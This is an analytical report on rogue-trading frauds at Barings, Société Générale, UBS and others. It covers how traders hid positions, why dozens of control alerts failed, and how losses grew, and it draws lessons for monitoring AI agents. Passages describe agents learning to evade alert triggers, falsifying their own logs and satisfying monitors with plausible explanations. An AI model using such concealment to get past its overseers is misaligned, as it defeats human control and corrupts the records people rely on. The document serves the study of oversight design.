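Monitoring that reduces small misconduct may not reduce the risk of a very large loss by the same proportion. Suppose a company loses $100,000 a year to petty theft and also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion, which adds $1 million to its average annual loss. Cutting petty theft by 22 percent saves $22,000, or 2 percent of the $1.1 million average. The same monitoring might also prevent the disaster, but the restaurant study is not evidence that it would. A server has an incentive to stop stealing drinks if he might lose his job over it, but a trader who has already hidden a ruinous loss may have an incentive to carry on.

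### Human motives and AI agents

The restaurant servers probably stole less because they feared dismissal or embarrassment. An AI agent may have neither fear, so the 22 percent figure does not predict how monitoring would affect it. Servers whose income from theft fell could also leave for another restaurant, whereas an AI agent that behaves badly will normally stay until someone removes it.

Resentment is even less likely to carry over to AI agents. Kosfeld and Falk's agents reduced their effort because they felt distrusted, and the callers' response to monitoring depended on how they thought the company treated them. A language model trained on human writing might imitate such reactions, but researchers would have to test that on the model. Until they do, the hidden cost of control is a weak argument against monitoring AI agents closely.

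The adviser figures are hard to apply to AI for a different reason. A firm that fires an adviser removes one person's habits, but replacing a bad AI agent with another copy of the same model may achieve little. A developer who corrects the model could improve every copy at once. A useful count of offenders would therefore have to distinguish between models and the tasks they perform, because copies of the same model are not independent observations of character.

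Other findings don't depend on human feelings. An agent that pursues whatever its developer measures may neglect what isn't measured, whether or not it resents being watched. If AI agents can learn what triggers an alert, a drop in alerts after a company installs a monitor could mean that they are behaving better or that they have found methods the monitor does not recognize. To tell the difference, the company needs a separate check that the agents cannot anticipate or alter.

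## How Leeson and Kerviel concealed their positions

Nick Leeson could hide losses at Barings because he ran both the trading and the record-keeping in Singapore. At Société Générale, other staff confirmed and settled Jérôme Kerviel's trades, so he entered false trades and cancelled them before anyone checked.

### Leeson's authority and account 88888

Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary that traded on the Singapore futures exchange, SIMEX. He was allowed to carry out clients' orders, but he could trade for Barings itself only as part of an arbitrage the bank called "switching". Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange, sell the same amount on the other, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Any move in the index would lose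 about as much money on one exchange as it made on the other, so the business carried little risk. Barings never allowed him to sell options.

The main official source on the Leeson case is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces some of the inquiry's figures, describes account 88888, which dates from July 1992. The Singapore firm's system listed it as an error account, which holds trades that staff cannot immediately reconcile, while SIMEX's system listed it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove it from the daily reports to London, and it stayed out of them until the bank collapsed.

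Leeson used account 88888 in three ways, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003), a barristers' summary of a High Court judgment. He booked unauthorized trades there. If his arbitrage positions did not match at the end of the day, he moved the excess into the account to make them appear to match. He also changed the prices of legitimate trades to make them look more profitable, and charged the difference to the account.

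### A hidden loss on January 20, 1995

The inquiry's figures for January 20, 1995 show one of these price changes. That day, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei futures from account 92000, which held the official arbitrage trades of Barings' Japanese securities company. Leeson acted for both sides. SIMEX allowed such a "cross trade" if the broker first called out the price three times in the trading pit and nobody else took it. The price was 18,950, and each contract was worth ¥500 per index point, so the trade was worth about ¥66.2 billion.

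Leeson would then have the settlement staff record a cross trade as several smaller trades at different prices. On this occasion, the prices in the books averaged 19,019, which was 69 points too high. On paper, account 88888 had therefore overpaid by 6,984 × 69 × ¥500, or about ¥240 million.

Barings as a whole had gained nothing, because it was on both sides of the trade. But account 92000 now showed a profit of ¥240 million, and the matching loss was in an account missing from London's daily reports. The varied prices made the trades appear to have taken place at different times of day, which helped convince Barings' staff in Japan that the profit came from arbitrage. Cross trades on four days that month moved a net ¥2.2 billion of false profit into account 92000. One of them moved ¥1.4 billion the other way, perhaps to keep the reported profit believable.

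Leeson still had to hide the loss from anyone who looked at the balance of account 88888. At the end of September 1992, he covered the deficit with a payment from London. It arrived on October 1, but he recorded it as arriving a day earlier. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made at the end of the month to bring the balance to zero, and reversed them the next day. He also sold options and credited the account with the premiums, the money buyers pay at the outset. This reduced the visible loss but exposed Barings to further losses.

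The High Court found that the Singapore auditors, Deloitte & Touche, were negligent in accepting that backdated payment. It did not blame them for failing to look for open positions in a futures account with a zero balance. Such an account can still hold an enormous position, but the court thought the auditors were entitled to assume that this one did not.

Leeson's control of the back office also covered paper records. The Independent quoted the inquiry's finding that he had given staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's statements and give him the other.

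### Cash from London

SIMEX required margin in cash, which none of these entries could provide. Leeson first used his customers' money. The exchange required his firm to collect significantly more margin from customers than it had to deposit, and he spent the difference on his own positions. By early 1994 he needed more, so he began asking London for dollars that he did not link to any particular customer.

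London sent the requested funds. When the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament in July 1995, he said that nobody had independently checked the requests or tried to reconcile them with known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers in London generally believed that they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. The Independent put the total funding at £742 million by the time of the collapse.

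Leeson's official business made the requests look less strange. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that the authorized arbitrage involved exceptionally large positions on two exchanges, and that senior managers in London did not seem to understand how much margin it required. Arbitrage can need cash in Singapore on a day when the matching position in Osaka gains just as much, but that gain brings in cash too, so the two positions together should need very little beyond initial margin. Anyone who had added up the cash flows on both exchanges would have had reason to doubt that the positions matched.

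The inquiry considered Leeson's control of both trading and settlement a serious failing. The High Court found that the arrangement was usual for small brokers in Singapore and increased the risk only slightly. But the court was deciding what risk the auditors should have seen in 1992 and 1993, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The court also blamed Barings for failing to supervise the way Leeson ran settlements. An independent head of settlements could have refused to change the prices.

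### Kerviel's fictitious trades

Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let clients bet on the price of a share or index. The bank cancels a turbo warrant if that price crosses a set barrier. His job was to quote prices for the warrants and hedge the risk. In July 2007 he also began trading other banks' warrants against futures, to profit from mispricing. His whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million. By January 18, 2008, he alone had bought €49 billion of index futures, almost 400 times the limit.

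*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, identified 947 fictitious transactions that offset Kerviel's real positions. The bank's systems included these trades when calculating risk, so his net position appeared small. His manager compared the desk's net position with its limit, but the fictitious trades had distorted that figure. The manager could have found the fraud by looking at the individual trades in the front-office database, but he did not do this regularly.

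Kerviel had to prevent the bank from asking counterparties to confirm his false trades. One way was to give a trade a start date well after the date he claimed to have agreed it. Banks customarily confirmed such trades only a few days before they took effect, so Kerviel could use a false trade for weeks, cancel it before the confirmation was due, and replace it with another. The operations division had no control specifically for cancelled or modified trades, so the repeated cancellations did not expose him.

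Kerviel also concealed his positions by trading with ClickOptions, a subsidiary that the bank owned outright. Staff did not confirm trades within the group. They compared the two companies' books once a month, and he cancelled his trades before or during that comparison. About a fifth of the 947 transactions used ClickOptions or a related internal name.

Most of the rest had no real counterparty. In 743 transactions, the counterparty field was blank or contained a placeholder such as "pending", which staff were allowed to use if a client's details were not yet in the system. The front-office system included these trades when it calculated risk, but did not pass them on to the back office or the accounts. Middle-office staff compared the two sets of records, and Kerviel cancelled the trades either before they asked about a discrepancy or when they did.

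The total of 947 is an estimate. The inspectors compiled it from Kerviel's cancelled trades that had suspicious features, and they could not be sure they had found them all. They also accepted that some of the 358 transactions with a blank field might have been honest mistakes.

### A fictitious loss on SolarWorld

Kerviel also had to hide profits, because his official job could not have produced them. An offsetting trade could conceal a gain while the position was open, but once he closed the position the gain was final, and he needed a fictitious loss to cancel it. On March 1, 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53:

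2,266,500 × (€53 − €63) = −€22,665,000

Because Kerviel had supposedly bought and sold the same number of shares, the pair of trades created no position and used none of his limit. It only reduced his recorded profit by €22.7 million. The two prices were so far apart that at least one must have differed from the market price by €5 or more. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this type, but most used placeholders or internal counterparties, and Kerviel cancelled them before settlement, as he did the others.

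Kerviel could also change the profit figure directly by entering a provision, an adjustment meant to correct errors in the bank's pricing models. Trading assistants normally entered provisions, but the software did not stop traders from doing so, and the bank checked provisions only at the end of the month. Provisions rarely exceeded €1 million. One that appeared on November 8, 2007 and disappeared the next day reduced the profit figure by about €528 million. The inspectors found at least nine suspicious entries. They could not match six of them exactly to hidden profits, and judged those six fraudulent largely because of their size.

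If someone questioned a trade, Kerviel gave a false explanation and sometimes forwarded an email that appeared to support it. The inspectors identified seven forged emails. None of the original messages were in the bank's email archive, and several of the emails contained anomalies such as an altered signature. Kerviel also varied his methods to avoid repeatedly explaining himself to the same people.

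Avoiding one check could expose Kerviel to another. In early January 2008, he changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from ClickOptions to an outside firm. The trades no longer looked internal, but the bank now included them when calculating what outside parties might owe it. The amount was enormous, and the questions that followed led to his discovery.

### Rusnak and Adoboli

John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, persuaded the back office that it did not need to confirm his fictitious options trades. He entered the options in pairs, one bought and one sold for the same premium, so that no money would change hands overall. The option he had supposedly sold expired the same day, while the one he had supposedly bought stayed on the books for weeks as an asset that concealed his losses. Eugene Ludwig, a former American bank regulator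 who investigated for Allied Irish Banks in 2002, found that the bank had also been checking Rusnak's valuations with exchange rates that came through Rusnak's own computer.

Kweku Adoboli of UBS in London used a method much closer to Kerviel's than to Leeson's. UBS discovered his fraud more than three years after *Mission Green* described Kerviel's. Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. To make his positions look hedged, he recorded fictitious fund trades with distant settlement dates. Banks often did not confirm such trades until settlement was near, so he had time to cancel or replace them. Both he and Kerviel had worked in support roles before they became traders, and knew how the checks worked.

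In all four cases, the trader could change information that other people used to check him. Leeson had the most control, because he managed the people who kept the records, but Kerviel needed little more than the ability to enter and cancel trades. An AI agent that writes the only log of its actions has a similar opportunity, unless someone compares the log with a bank statement or a supplier's record of an order.

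### What the managers knew

The bank's inspectors concluded that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his colleagues on the trading side knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. Kerviel maintains that his superiors did know.

Société Générale accepted part of Kerviel's claim. It acknowledged that his first manager had tolerated bets outside his job on the direction of share prices and indices, provided he closed them by the end of the day. The two men exchanged emails about these bets from November 2004. In July 2005 the manager found that Kerviel had held an unhedged position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz overnight, and reprimanded him without making a formal record. So at least one superior knew that Kerviel went beyond his assignment. That makes it more plausible that others later ignored what he was doing, but the manager's knowledge of a €10 million position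 doesn't show that anyone knew about positions of €49 billion.

The inspectors also found indications that a trading assistant in the operations division had helped Kerviel. The assistant had entered 115 of the fictitious trades, and on the last day of 2007 he sent Kerviel an email whose subject line included "€1,464,129,513", close to the hidden profit at that date. The inspectors could not question the assistant about this because of the criminal investigation, and they left it to the courts to decide whether he had colluded. The investigating judges sent only Kerviel to trial.

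A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. The criminal courts rejected his argument that the bank had known about his trading. In 2014 France's highest court upheld the conviction but overturned the damages, because the lower court had not taken the bank's failings in supervision into account. An appeal court in Versailles reduced the damages to €1 million in 2016. These rulings support his complaint that the bank shared responsibility for the loss, but not his claim that his superiors knew about his trading.

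At Barings too, the managers had information they may not have understood. Leeson had removed account 88888 from the daily reports, but it still appeared in a separate margin file sent to London. According to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, the Singapore government's investigators, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that London received details of the margin calls every day. The British inquiry also found that some information about the account was available in London but nobody had analyzed it.

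### How far to trust the inquiries

An inquiry can establish what a trader entered in a computer much more reliably than what his manager was thinking. Société Générale's inspectors matched the bank's records of futures against those of the outside institution that held them. This is strong evidence for the size of Kerviel's main positions. The inspectors could not do the same for his shares, because the bank was still sorting out large discrepancies in its share records.

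The inspectors' conclusion about Kerviel's superiors deserves more caution. The inspectors worked for the bank, which was seeking damages from Kerviel and would have had a weaker claim if his managers had approved the trades. They could not interview his first manager, who had left the bank, and they did not search every mailbox or listen to every telephone recording. Their criticisms of the bank are easier to believe, because the bank had little to gain from admitting that its supervision was weak or that it lacked controls that would probably have exposed the fraud.

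The British inquiry into Barings was independent of the bank, but it did not have access to all the documents in Singapore, and Leeson declined to cooperate. It could not determine whether he had acted alone. His solicitors said its conclusions were inaccurate in various respects but gave no details.

The inquiry also had a conflict of interest. The Bank of England had supervised Barings, and its Governor chaired the board that ran the inquiry. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* argues that the board traced responsibility carefully within Barings but not within the Bank. This is somewhat harsh, since the board's independent members reviewed the Bank's role separately and criticized several of its decisions. Singapore's report had a similar weakness. The Independent noted that it did not mention the role of Singapore's central bank.

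## The warnings that preceded discovery

Control staff at Société Générale questioned Kerviel's trades dozens of times before the bank caught him, and Barings and UBS also had warnings. A control alert is a recorded signal from a check, a limit or an outside party that an agent's activity is abnormal. If a bank had many alerts and still missed the fraud, adding more checks may help less than changing how people respond to them.

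### Counting the alerts at Société Générale

In *Mission Green*, the inspectors at Société Générale counted an email exchange about Kerviel's transactions as an alert if it involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. They found 74 alerts, dating from June 2006 to January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and thought further investigation of these could have exposed it. They linked another 25 indirectly, usually because fraudulent trades had only partly caused the anomaly. They could not link the other 10 to the fraud.

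| Control | What staff checked | Direct link | Indirect link | No established link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and back office | Whether both systems held the same trades | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Front office and accounts | Monthly differences in results | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Trade entry | Whether the recorded terms were correct | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Futures clearing | Whether records matched the clearing firm's | 1 | 0 | 0 |
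| Settlement | Trades that the back office could not process or match | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Broker commissions | Whether fees matched invoices | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group companies | Whether the bank's books matched its subsidiary's | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounting review | Large changes in account balances | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Counterparty risk | What outside parties might owe the bank | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital requirement | How much capital the trades required | 1 | 0 | 0 |
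| Market risk | Risk limits and stress tests | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| Total | | 39 | 25 | 10 |

This definition leaves out warnings that nobody discussed by email. One alert began as a telephone call, and the inspectors included it only because Kerviel replied in writing. They also counted some problems more than once, when different people wrote about them. Kerviel started one of the 39 alerts by asking why he had been charged €1.2 million in commissions. The amount surprised the operations staff too, but their task was only to check it against the invoices.

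Press reports gave other totals. *SocGen Pounded on Losses and Revelations* (2008) gave 75, citing the preliminary report that a committee of the bank's board released that February. The inspectors had dropped one of those alerts by May, which accounts for the difference. In *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, the trade publication Risk.net reported 93 alerts but gave no breakdown. It was probably also describing the February report, because it mentioned no evidence of an accomplice, and by May the inspectors had found signs that Kerviel's assistant helped him. *Mission Green* does not explain the higher figure. The count of 74 is easier to trust because the inspectors listed every alert.

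### Why staff closed the alerts

In April 2007, staff found a gap of €95 million between the front office's results and the accounts, most of it from three futures trades with no named counterparty. Finance staff asked for proof and brought up the use of fictitious trades at a meeting of the accounts committee. In June, the bank's books differed from those of ClickOptions by €1.1 billion on one set of trades and €0.5 billion on another. The accountants asked the operations division for an explanation, as their procedures required. They accepted the answer that someone had entered the wrong counterparty and did not tell their superiors.

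The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow procedure. The procedures generally required staff to resolve a discrepancy, and Kerviel could do that for them by cancelling the trade. Staff were not required to check whether his explanation was true or to report a large anomaly to a superior, and they rarely did either on their own initiative. When Kerviel exceeded a limit, the market-risk team blamed recurring problems in recording trades. It told him and his managers about the excess, then made sure that the figure returned to normal.

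Telling a superior did not always help. In April and May 2007, the middle office informed two senior trading managers of anomalies that Kerviel had explained incoherently, and neither reacted. In July, one of those managers learned that Kerviel's main trading account had borrowed €500 million twice. He asked Kerviel only whether the loans needed renewing, and Kerviel said they did not. A rule requiring staff to escalate alerts would have sent more alerts to managers who, like the staff, were willing to take Kerviel's word.

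### The Eurex letters

Eurex, a futures exchange, sent the bank two letters about Kerviel in November 2007, which are not included in the 74 alerts. When asking about his strategy, Eurex mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures on the DAX, Germany's main share index, within two hours. These contracts were worth nearly €1.2 billion, almost ten times his desk's risk limit. The purchases did not prove misconduct, because they could have stayed within the limit if he had hedged them, but they gave the bank good reason to ask for evidence of the hedge.

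The bank's compliance staff passed Kerviel's explanations to his direct manager to verify. Kerviel had not fully answered Eurex's questions, and he had contradicted the exchange about the direction of his positions. Eurex was wrong about the direction, which may have made Kerviel's answer more believable. The manager did not react, and nobody above him in the trading hierarchy knew about the letters. In its second reply, on December 10, the compliance department offered a conference call, but Eurex did not respond.

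Eurex and Fimat, the brokerage subsidiary Kerviel used, both had records of real trades that he could not cancel. Fimat began its own inquiry that month because income at one of its desks had grown quickly. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the increase in trading, but Fimat's management thought this premature. The inquiry was still unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

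### The alert that came back

Kerviel had eight fictitious forwards (private agreements to trade at a later date) on the books at the end of 2007. He changed the counterparty from ClickOptions to an outside broker, and the bank's records showed the change from January 3, 2008. An employee noticed that the direction of the trades in Kerviel's document did not match the computer entry and emailed him to resolve it.

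On January 7, the risk department calculated a counterparty risk of €2.3 billion on the broker. The amount was so large that staff suspected an error. The next day they referred the alert to a front-office support team without mentioning the amount, and an employee there asked Kerviel to explain. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late". The employee later admitted not having understood this. On January 9, a colleague twice asked Kerviel to correct the problem, and that evening he said he had cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared from the next day's report, so the risk department considered the matter closed.

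But the back office had sent its records to the accounting department on January 8, before Kerviel cancelled anything. The accountants needed them to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold. On January 15, they found that the eight trades added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total used to set that requirement. The support team replied that Kerviel had cancelled the trades. That answer had satisfied the risk department, but the accountants also needed to know whether the trades belonged in the accounts for December 31.

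Kerviel claimed that another accounting team had approved the way he recorded the trades, but that team found no trace of any approval. The middle office said it had received the necessary confirmations, but they were forged. By January 17, Kerviel had learned that the capital charge was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker. He then said the real counterparty was a different firm, which would have reduced the figure to about €390 million. Staff asked him for a signed contract or another formal document.

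The following day, accounting staff called the front office, although no standard procedure required it. A front-office employee was surprised that the trades were so large and that the counterparty was a broker, and went to question Kerviel in person. Kerviel sent him another forged document. After a meeting that evening, staff decided to call the supposed counterparty on Saturday, January 19, and the call revealed that the transaction was fictitious.

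The bank could have called the broker on January 8. In the eleven days before it did, Kerviel was still building the position that the bank lost €6.4 billion unwinding. The second investigation succeeded partly because the accountants had a copy of the records that he could not alter, and partly because he could not answer their question by making the trades disappear.

### Warnings at Barings

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and pointed out many of its weaknesses. They recommended that Leeson, who was a trader, stop running the back office. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that management acted on the audit's recommendations too slowly or not at all. According to Hansard, the Chancellor told Parliament that Barings failed to implement the recommendation about the back office. He also found it hard to see how the Singapore firm's outside auditor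 could have called its controls satisfactory for 1994.

Barings could have acted on the internal audit without suspecting Leeson of anything, although the audit did not identify a suspicious trade. Société Générale had a similar opportunity. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reports that, after visits in 2006 and 2007, French banking inspectors recommended that the bank strengthen the security of its operations.

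Barings also had reason to doubt Leeson's profits. Its managers acknowledged at one point that his arbitrage brought in more than 60 percent of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. Competition normally keeps the profit on such low-risk trades small. The inquiry concluded that managers should have recognized the profits as abnormal long before the collapse.

By the end, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings had sent twice the entire group's capital to Singapore. Leeson's managers could have noticed this without understanding his accounts, but they were used to large requests for cash.

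### Warnings at UBS

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined UBS £29.7 million over the failures that allowed Adoboli to lose $2.3 billion. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) describes four breaches of his desk's risk limits between June 23 and July 15, 2011. On one occasion, his supervisor congratulated the desk on that day's profit and reminded it to ask permission before exceeding a limit. On two others, managers took no specific action.

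UBS had a system that was supposed to alert supervisors to cancelled, amended and late trades. It sent the reports on Adoboli's fund trades to a supervisor who was no longer responsible for his desk. The equivalent reports on futures did not work until August 26, less than three weeks before UBS discovered the fraud, and the system then sent them only to the traders on the desk.

Other checks found discrepancies. On August 19, the desk's supervisor learned of internal futures trades with no matching entry on the other side. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some fund trades and had used the futures as a substitute. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate. That month, Adoboli also asked the staff who verified profits to leave $1.6 billion of gains and losses out of the reported results while he corrected supposed errors. A junior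 employee did not adequately challenge the requests.

A separate month-end check found a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs in July. Staff raised it with senior managers, and a risk committee discussed it on or after August 24 but decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the discrepancy on August 31, two weeks before UBS discovered his fraud.

After Kerviel's fraud, risk staff at UBS suggested a special review of controls over exchange-traded funds, the business in which Adoboli worked. They dropped the idea in 2010 because internal auditors had recently reviewed the desk. In July 2011, auditors raised a significant concern about the data used to generate supervisory alerts, but the deadline for fixing the problem was the end of the year. UBS settled early with the FSA, so these findings were never tested in a contested hearing, but the FSA based them on an independent investigation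 that UBS had commissioned.

### Were there really 39 chances to catch Kerviel?

Suppose each of the 39 directly linked alerts had a 10 percent chance of exposing Kerviel, whatever happened with the others. The chance that all would fail is

0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 percent

One of the 39 alerts, the capital calculation, did expose him. If each alert independently had a 10 percent chance of exposing him, the chance that the other 38 would all fail is about 1.8 percent. So either the bank was very unlucky, the chance per alert was much lower than 10 percent, or the alerts tended to fail together. If the chance per alert was only 1.8 percent, 38 independent alerts would all fail about half the time. These figures don't show whether the alerts failed because each had a low chance of exposing him or because they shared a cause of failure, but the alerts themselves provide evidence of shared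 causes.

Kerviel answered most of the questions, and he could use what he learned from one to prepare for the next. Two employees raised all ten alerts about differences between front- and back-office records, and one employee raised four of the five about discrepancies with ClickOptions. Someone who has already accepted a trader's explanation may be more willing to accept it again. Several alerts in April and May 2007 also concerned the same problem with cancelled warrants.

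Kerviel's trading assistant may have been another shared cause of the failed checks, because other control staff usually went to him first with questions about Kerviel's trades. In July 2007, he passed on Kerviel's explanation of a discrepancy unchanged, so it appeared to come from someone independent. If the assistant was colluding with Kerviel, he could have weakened many checks at once.

Ten of the bank's controls produced at least one directly linked alert. If all the alerts from each control succeeded or failed together, Kerviel faced ten independent chances of discovery. At 10 percent each, he would have escaped all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A cause of failure shared by every control would make his escape still more likely. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that everyone at the bank would believe whatever he said, and otherwise each alert had an independent 20 percent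 chance of exposing him. The average chance per alert would still be 10 percent, but all 39 would fail about half the time.

This is a problem for any plan to make AI agents safe by adding monitors. If every monitor asks the agent for an explanation and accepts a plausible answer, thirty monitors may provide little more protection than one. A monitor that checks outside records adds more protection because it does not depend on the agent's honesty.

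### How many honest traders set off alerts?

When members of Parliament criticized Barings' managers, the Chancellor replied, "I have hindsight. The board has hindsight." The same caution applies to Kerviel's alerts, because the inspectors already knew he was a fraudster when they searched for emails about him. No one has published how many similar alerts honest traders produced, so nobody knows how strongly an alert predicted fraud.

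Suppose a bank has 1,000 traders, and one of them is a rogue who is certain to set off 39 such alerts. If 2 percent of the honest traders also set off 39, about 20 innocent people will look like him, and each suspect has only about a 5 percent chance of being the rogue. If only one honest trader does, the chance is 50 percent. This example is invented, but it shows that 39 alerts could be weak or strong evidence depending on how many honest traders set off as many, which the real bank did not report.

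*Mission Green* contains some hints that false alarms were common. Kerviel reported a €25 million profit from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, and his authorized business of that kind could explain only about €3 million of it. But 14 of the 143 traders in his division reported more than €25 million. Some other desks had cash balances as large as his for legitimate reasons, though a desk doing work similar to his authorized job had much smaller ones. At UBS, junior operations staff expected Adoboli's desk to produce many discrepancies, so they did not investigate or escalate new ones.

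After the fraud, Société Générale searched its trading businesses for people who had used techniques like Kerviel's or shown other warning signs, such as taking little vacation or earning abnormal profits. Inspectors examined 315 people and concluded that none had used his methods. This is the nearest thing to a measure of false alarms, but the search used different criteria from the 74 alerts. Kerviel's fraud was also known by then, so another rogue trader would have had good reason to stop.

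The objection is much weaker when a check takes little effort. If calling a counterparty has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a loss of €4.9 billion, the call is worth €49,000 on average. Many of Kerviel's fictitious trades had no named counterparty, but staff could have insisted on a name and then called, and this would have been justified even if they thought fraud was unlikely.

Limit breaches at JPMorgan and warning emails at Knight Capital also preceded large losses, but a list of disasters cannot show how often such warnings are false alarms. That requires counting alerts in ordinary periods too. Companies using AI agents could record every alert and thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases, including some with no alert. Investigators would need records the agents could not change. Otherwise, they would count an alert about well-hidden misconduct as a false alarm.

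## How long concealment lasted and how losses grew

Rogue traders have deceived their employers for periods ranging from a few months to 11 years, and the longest deceptions did not cause the largest losses. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, lost $1.1 billion over 11 years. Kerviel's €6.4 billion loss came from positions he built in less than three weeks.

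| Case | First hidden act | Discovery | Concealment period | Early loss | Final loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings (Leeson) | July 1992 | February 1995 | 2 years 8 months | About £2 million by end of 1992 | £827 million; £927 million after closing out | Margin calls exceeded the bank's cash, and Leeson fled |
| Daiwa (Iguchi) | 1984 | July 1995 | About 11 years | $200,000 | $1.1 billion | He confessed by letter |
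| Sumitomo (Yasuo Hamanaka, copper) | Mid-1980s | June 1996 | About 10 years | "Small" | $2.6 billion | He confessed |
| Allfirst (Rusnak) | 1997 | February 2002 | About 5 years | $29 million by end of 1997 | $691 million | Back office could not confirm trades |
| National Australia Bank (currency options desk) | October 2003 or earlier | January 2004 | At least 3 months | – | A$360 million | A junior colleague spoke up |
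| Société Générale (Kerviel) | July 2005 | January 2008 | 2 years 6 months | None; hidden position of about €10 million | €4.9 billion | Staff called a supposed counterparty |
| UBS (Adoboli) | October 2008 | September 2011 | 2 years 11 months | – | $2.3 billion | He confessed |
| Petro-Diamond Singapore, a Mitsubishi oil-trading subsidiary | January 2019 | August 2019 | 7 months | – | About $320 million | Colleagues examined a trader's deals while he was away |

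Some of these dates are uncertain. The UBS start date comes from the criminal charges against Adoboli. For Daiwa, The Independent's *Rogue trader's illicit deals cost Japanese bank pounds 700m* put the first hidden loss in 1984, but the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995) reported that Iguchi admitted to a 12-year period when he pleaded guilty.

When the Daiwa deception ended depends on who counts as the principal. Iguchi's confession reached the bank's president on July 21, 1995, but the bank did not tell the Federal Reserve until September 18. American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss* reported the government's allegation that executives spent those two months trying to hide the loss from regulators. Daiwa said it had needed the time for an internal inquiry. Iguchi accused at least two senior managers of urging him to continue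 the cover-up, but the bank denied this. *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited* (1995), a Federal Reserve order issued with New York State, said the loss had "purportedly remained undetected" for years, which leaves open whether anyone else at the bank knew.

### Daiwa's 11 years

A doubling time is the time a loss takes to double if it grows at a steady percentage rate. If a loss grows from L₀ to L₁ over a period t,

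doubling time = t ÷ log₂(L₁ ÷ L₀)

Iguchi's loss grew 5,500-fold in 132 months, from $200,000 to $1.1 billion. It doubled 12.4 times, or once every 10.6 months on average. Using the 12 years given in his guilty plea, the average would be 11.6 months.

But this calculation uses only the first and last figures, and the losses could have grown very differently in between. Roberts, in *Old Money*, a short history of rogue trading, gives Iguchi's average loss as $400,000 per working day. At that constant pace, he would have been $550 million down after five and a half years. If his total loss had doubled every 10.6 months, he would have been only about $15 million down by then.

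Catching him a year earlier would have saved Daiwa about $100 million if his losses grew steadily, but more than half of the $1.1 billion if they kept doubling.

Iguchi's losses probably followed a pattern somewhere between a slow drain and snowballing. The Independent described them as snowballing, and Iguchi's authority grew over the period. He began trading in 1984 and became head of the bank's US Treasury bond operations in 1986, according to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. But the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the losses came from about 30,000 trades, or roughly 11 per working day, with an average loss of about $37,000. That many trades could produce a slow drain, although the average would be the same if a few hundred of them caused most of the losses.

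### Barings' last eight weeks

The Barings inquiry reconstructed Leeson's losses at the end of each year, so it is much clearer how they grew. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the figures, and the doubling times can be calculated from them.

| Date | Cumulative hidden loss | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | About £2 million | – |
| End of 1993 | £23 million | 3.4 months |
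| End of 1994 | £208 million | 3.8 months |
| February 27, 1995 | £827 million | 29 days |

Leeson lost three-quarters of the £827 million in the last eight weeks, the final 6 percent of the period in which he concealed his losses. Closing out his positions cost another £100 million.

The final losses grew less steadily than even the 29-day figure suggests. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, at one point in early February Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. Then all his markets moved against him, and he lost most of the money in two weeks. A quarter of Barings' eventual gross losses came on a single day. If the total is £927 million, that is about £230 million, more than Leeson had lost in the previous two and a half years.

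Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if it had found the account at the end of 1994, or even a month later. *Doubling* (Brown and Steenbeek, 2001), a study of Leeson's trading, cites the Singapore inquiry's estimate that the loss at the end of January 1995 was about a quarter of the final loss.

### Kerviel's profit

Kerviel's first significant hidden position, in July 2005, was about €10 million of Allianz shares. By August 2006 his hidden share positions had reached about €140 million. He then turned to index futures and bet that the market would fall. According to Société Générale, this position was about €850 million on January 24, 2007, €5.6 billion at the end of March and more than €30 billion on July 19. He closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed that one too.

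On December 31, 2007, Kerviel had no hidden index position and a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. If the bank had caught him that day, it would have faced a scandal but still made money. Between January 2 and January 18 he bought €49 billion of futures, now betting on a rise. The bank discovered the position on January 20 and sold it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion, or 13 percent of the position's value. Subtracting the earlier profit gives the usually reported loss of €4.9 billion.

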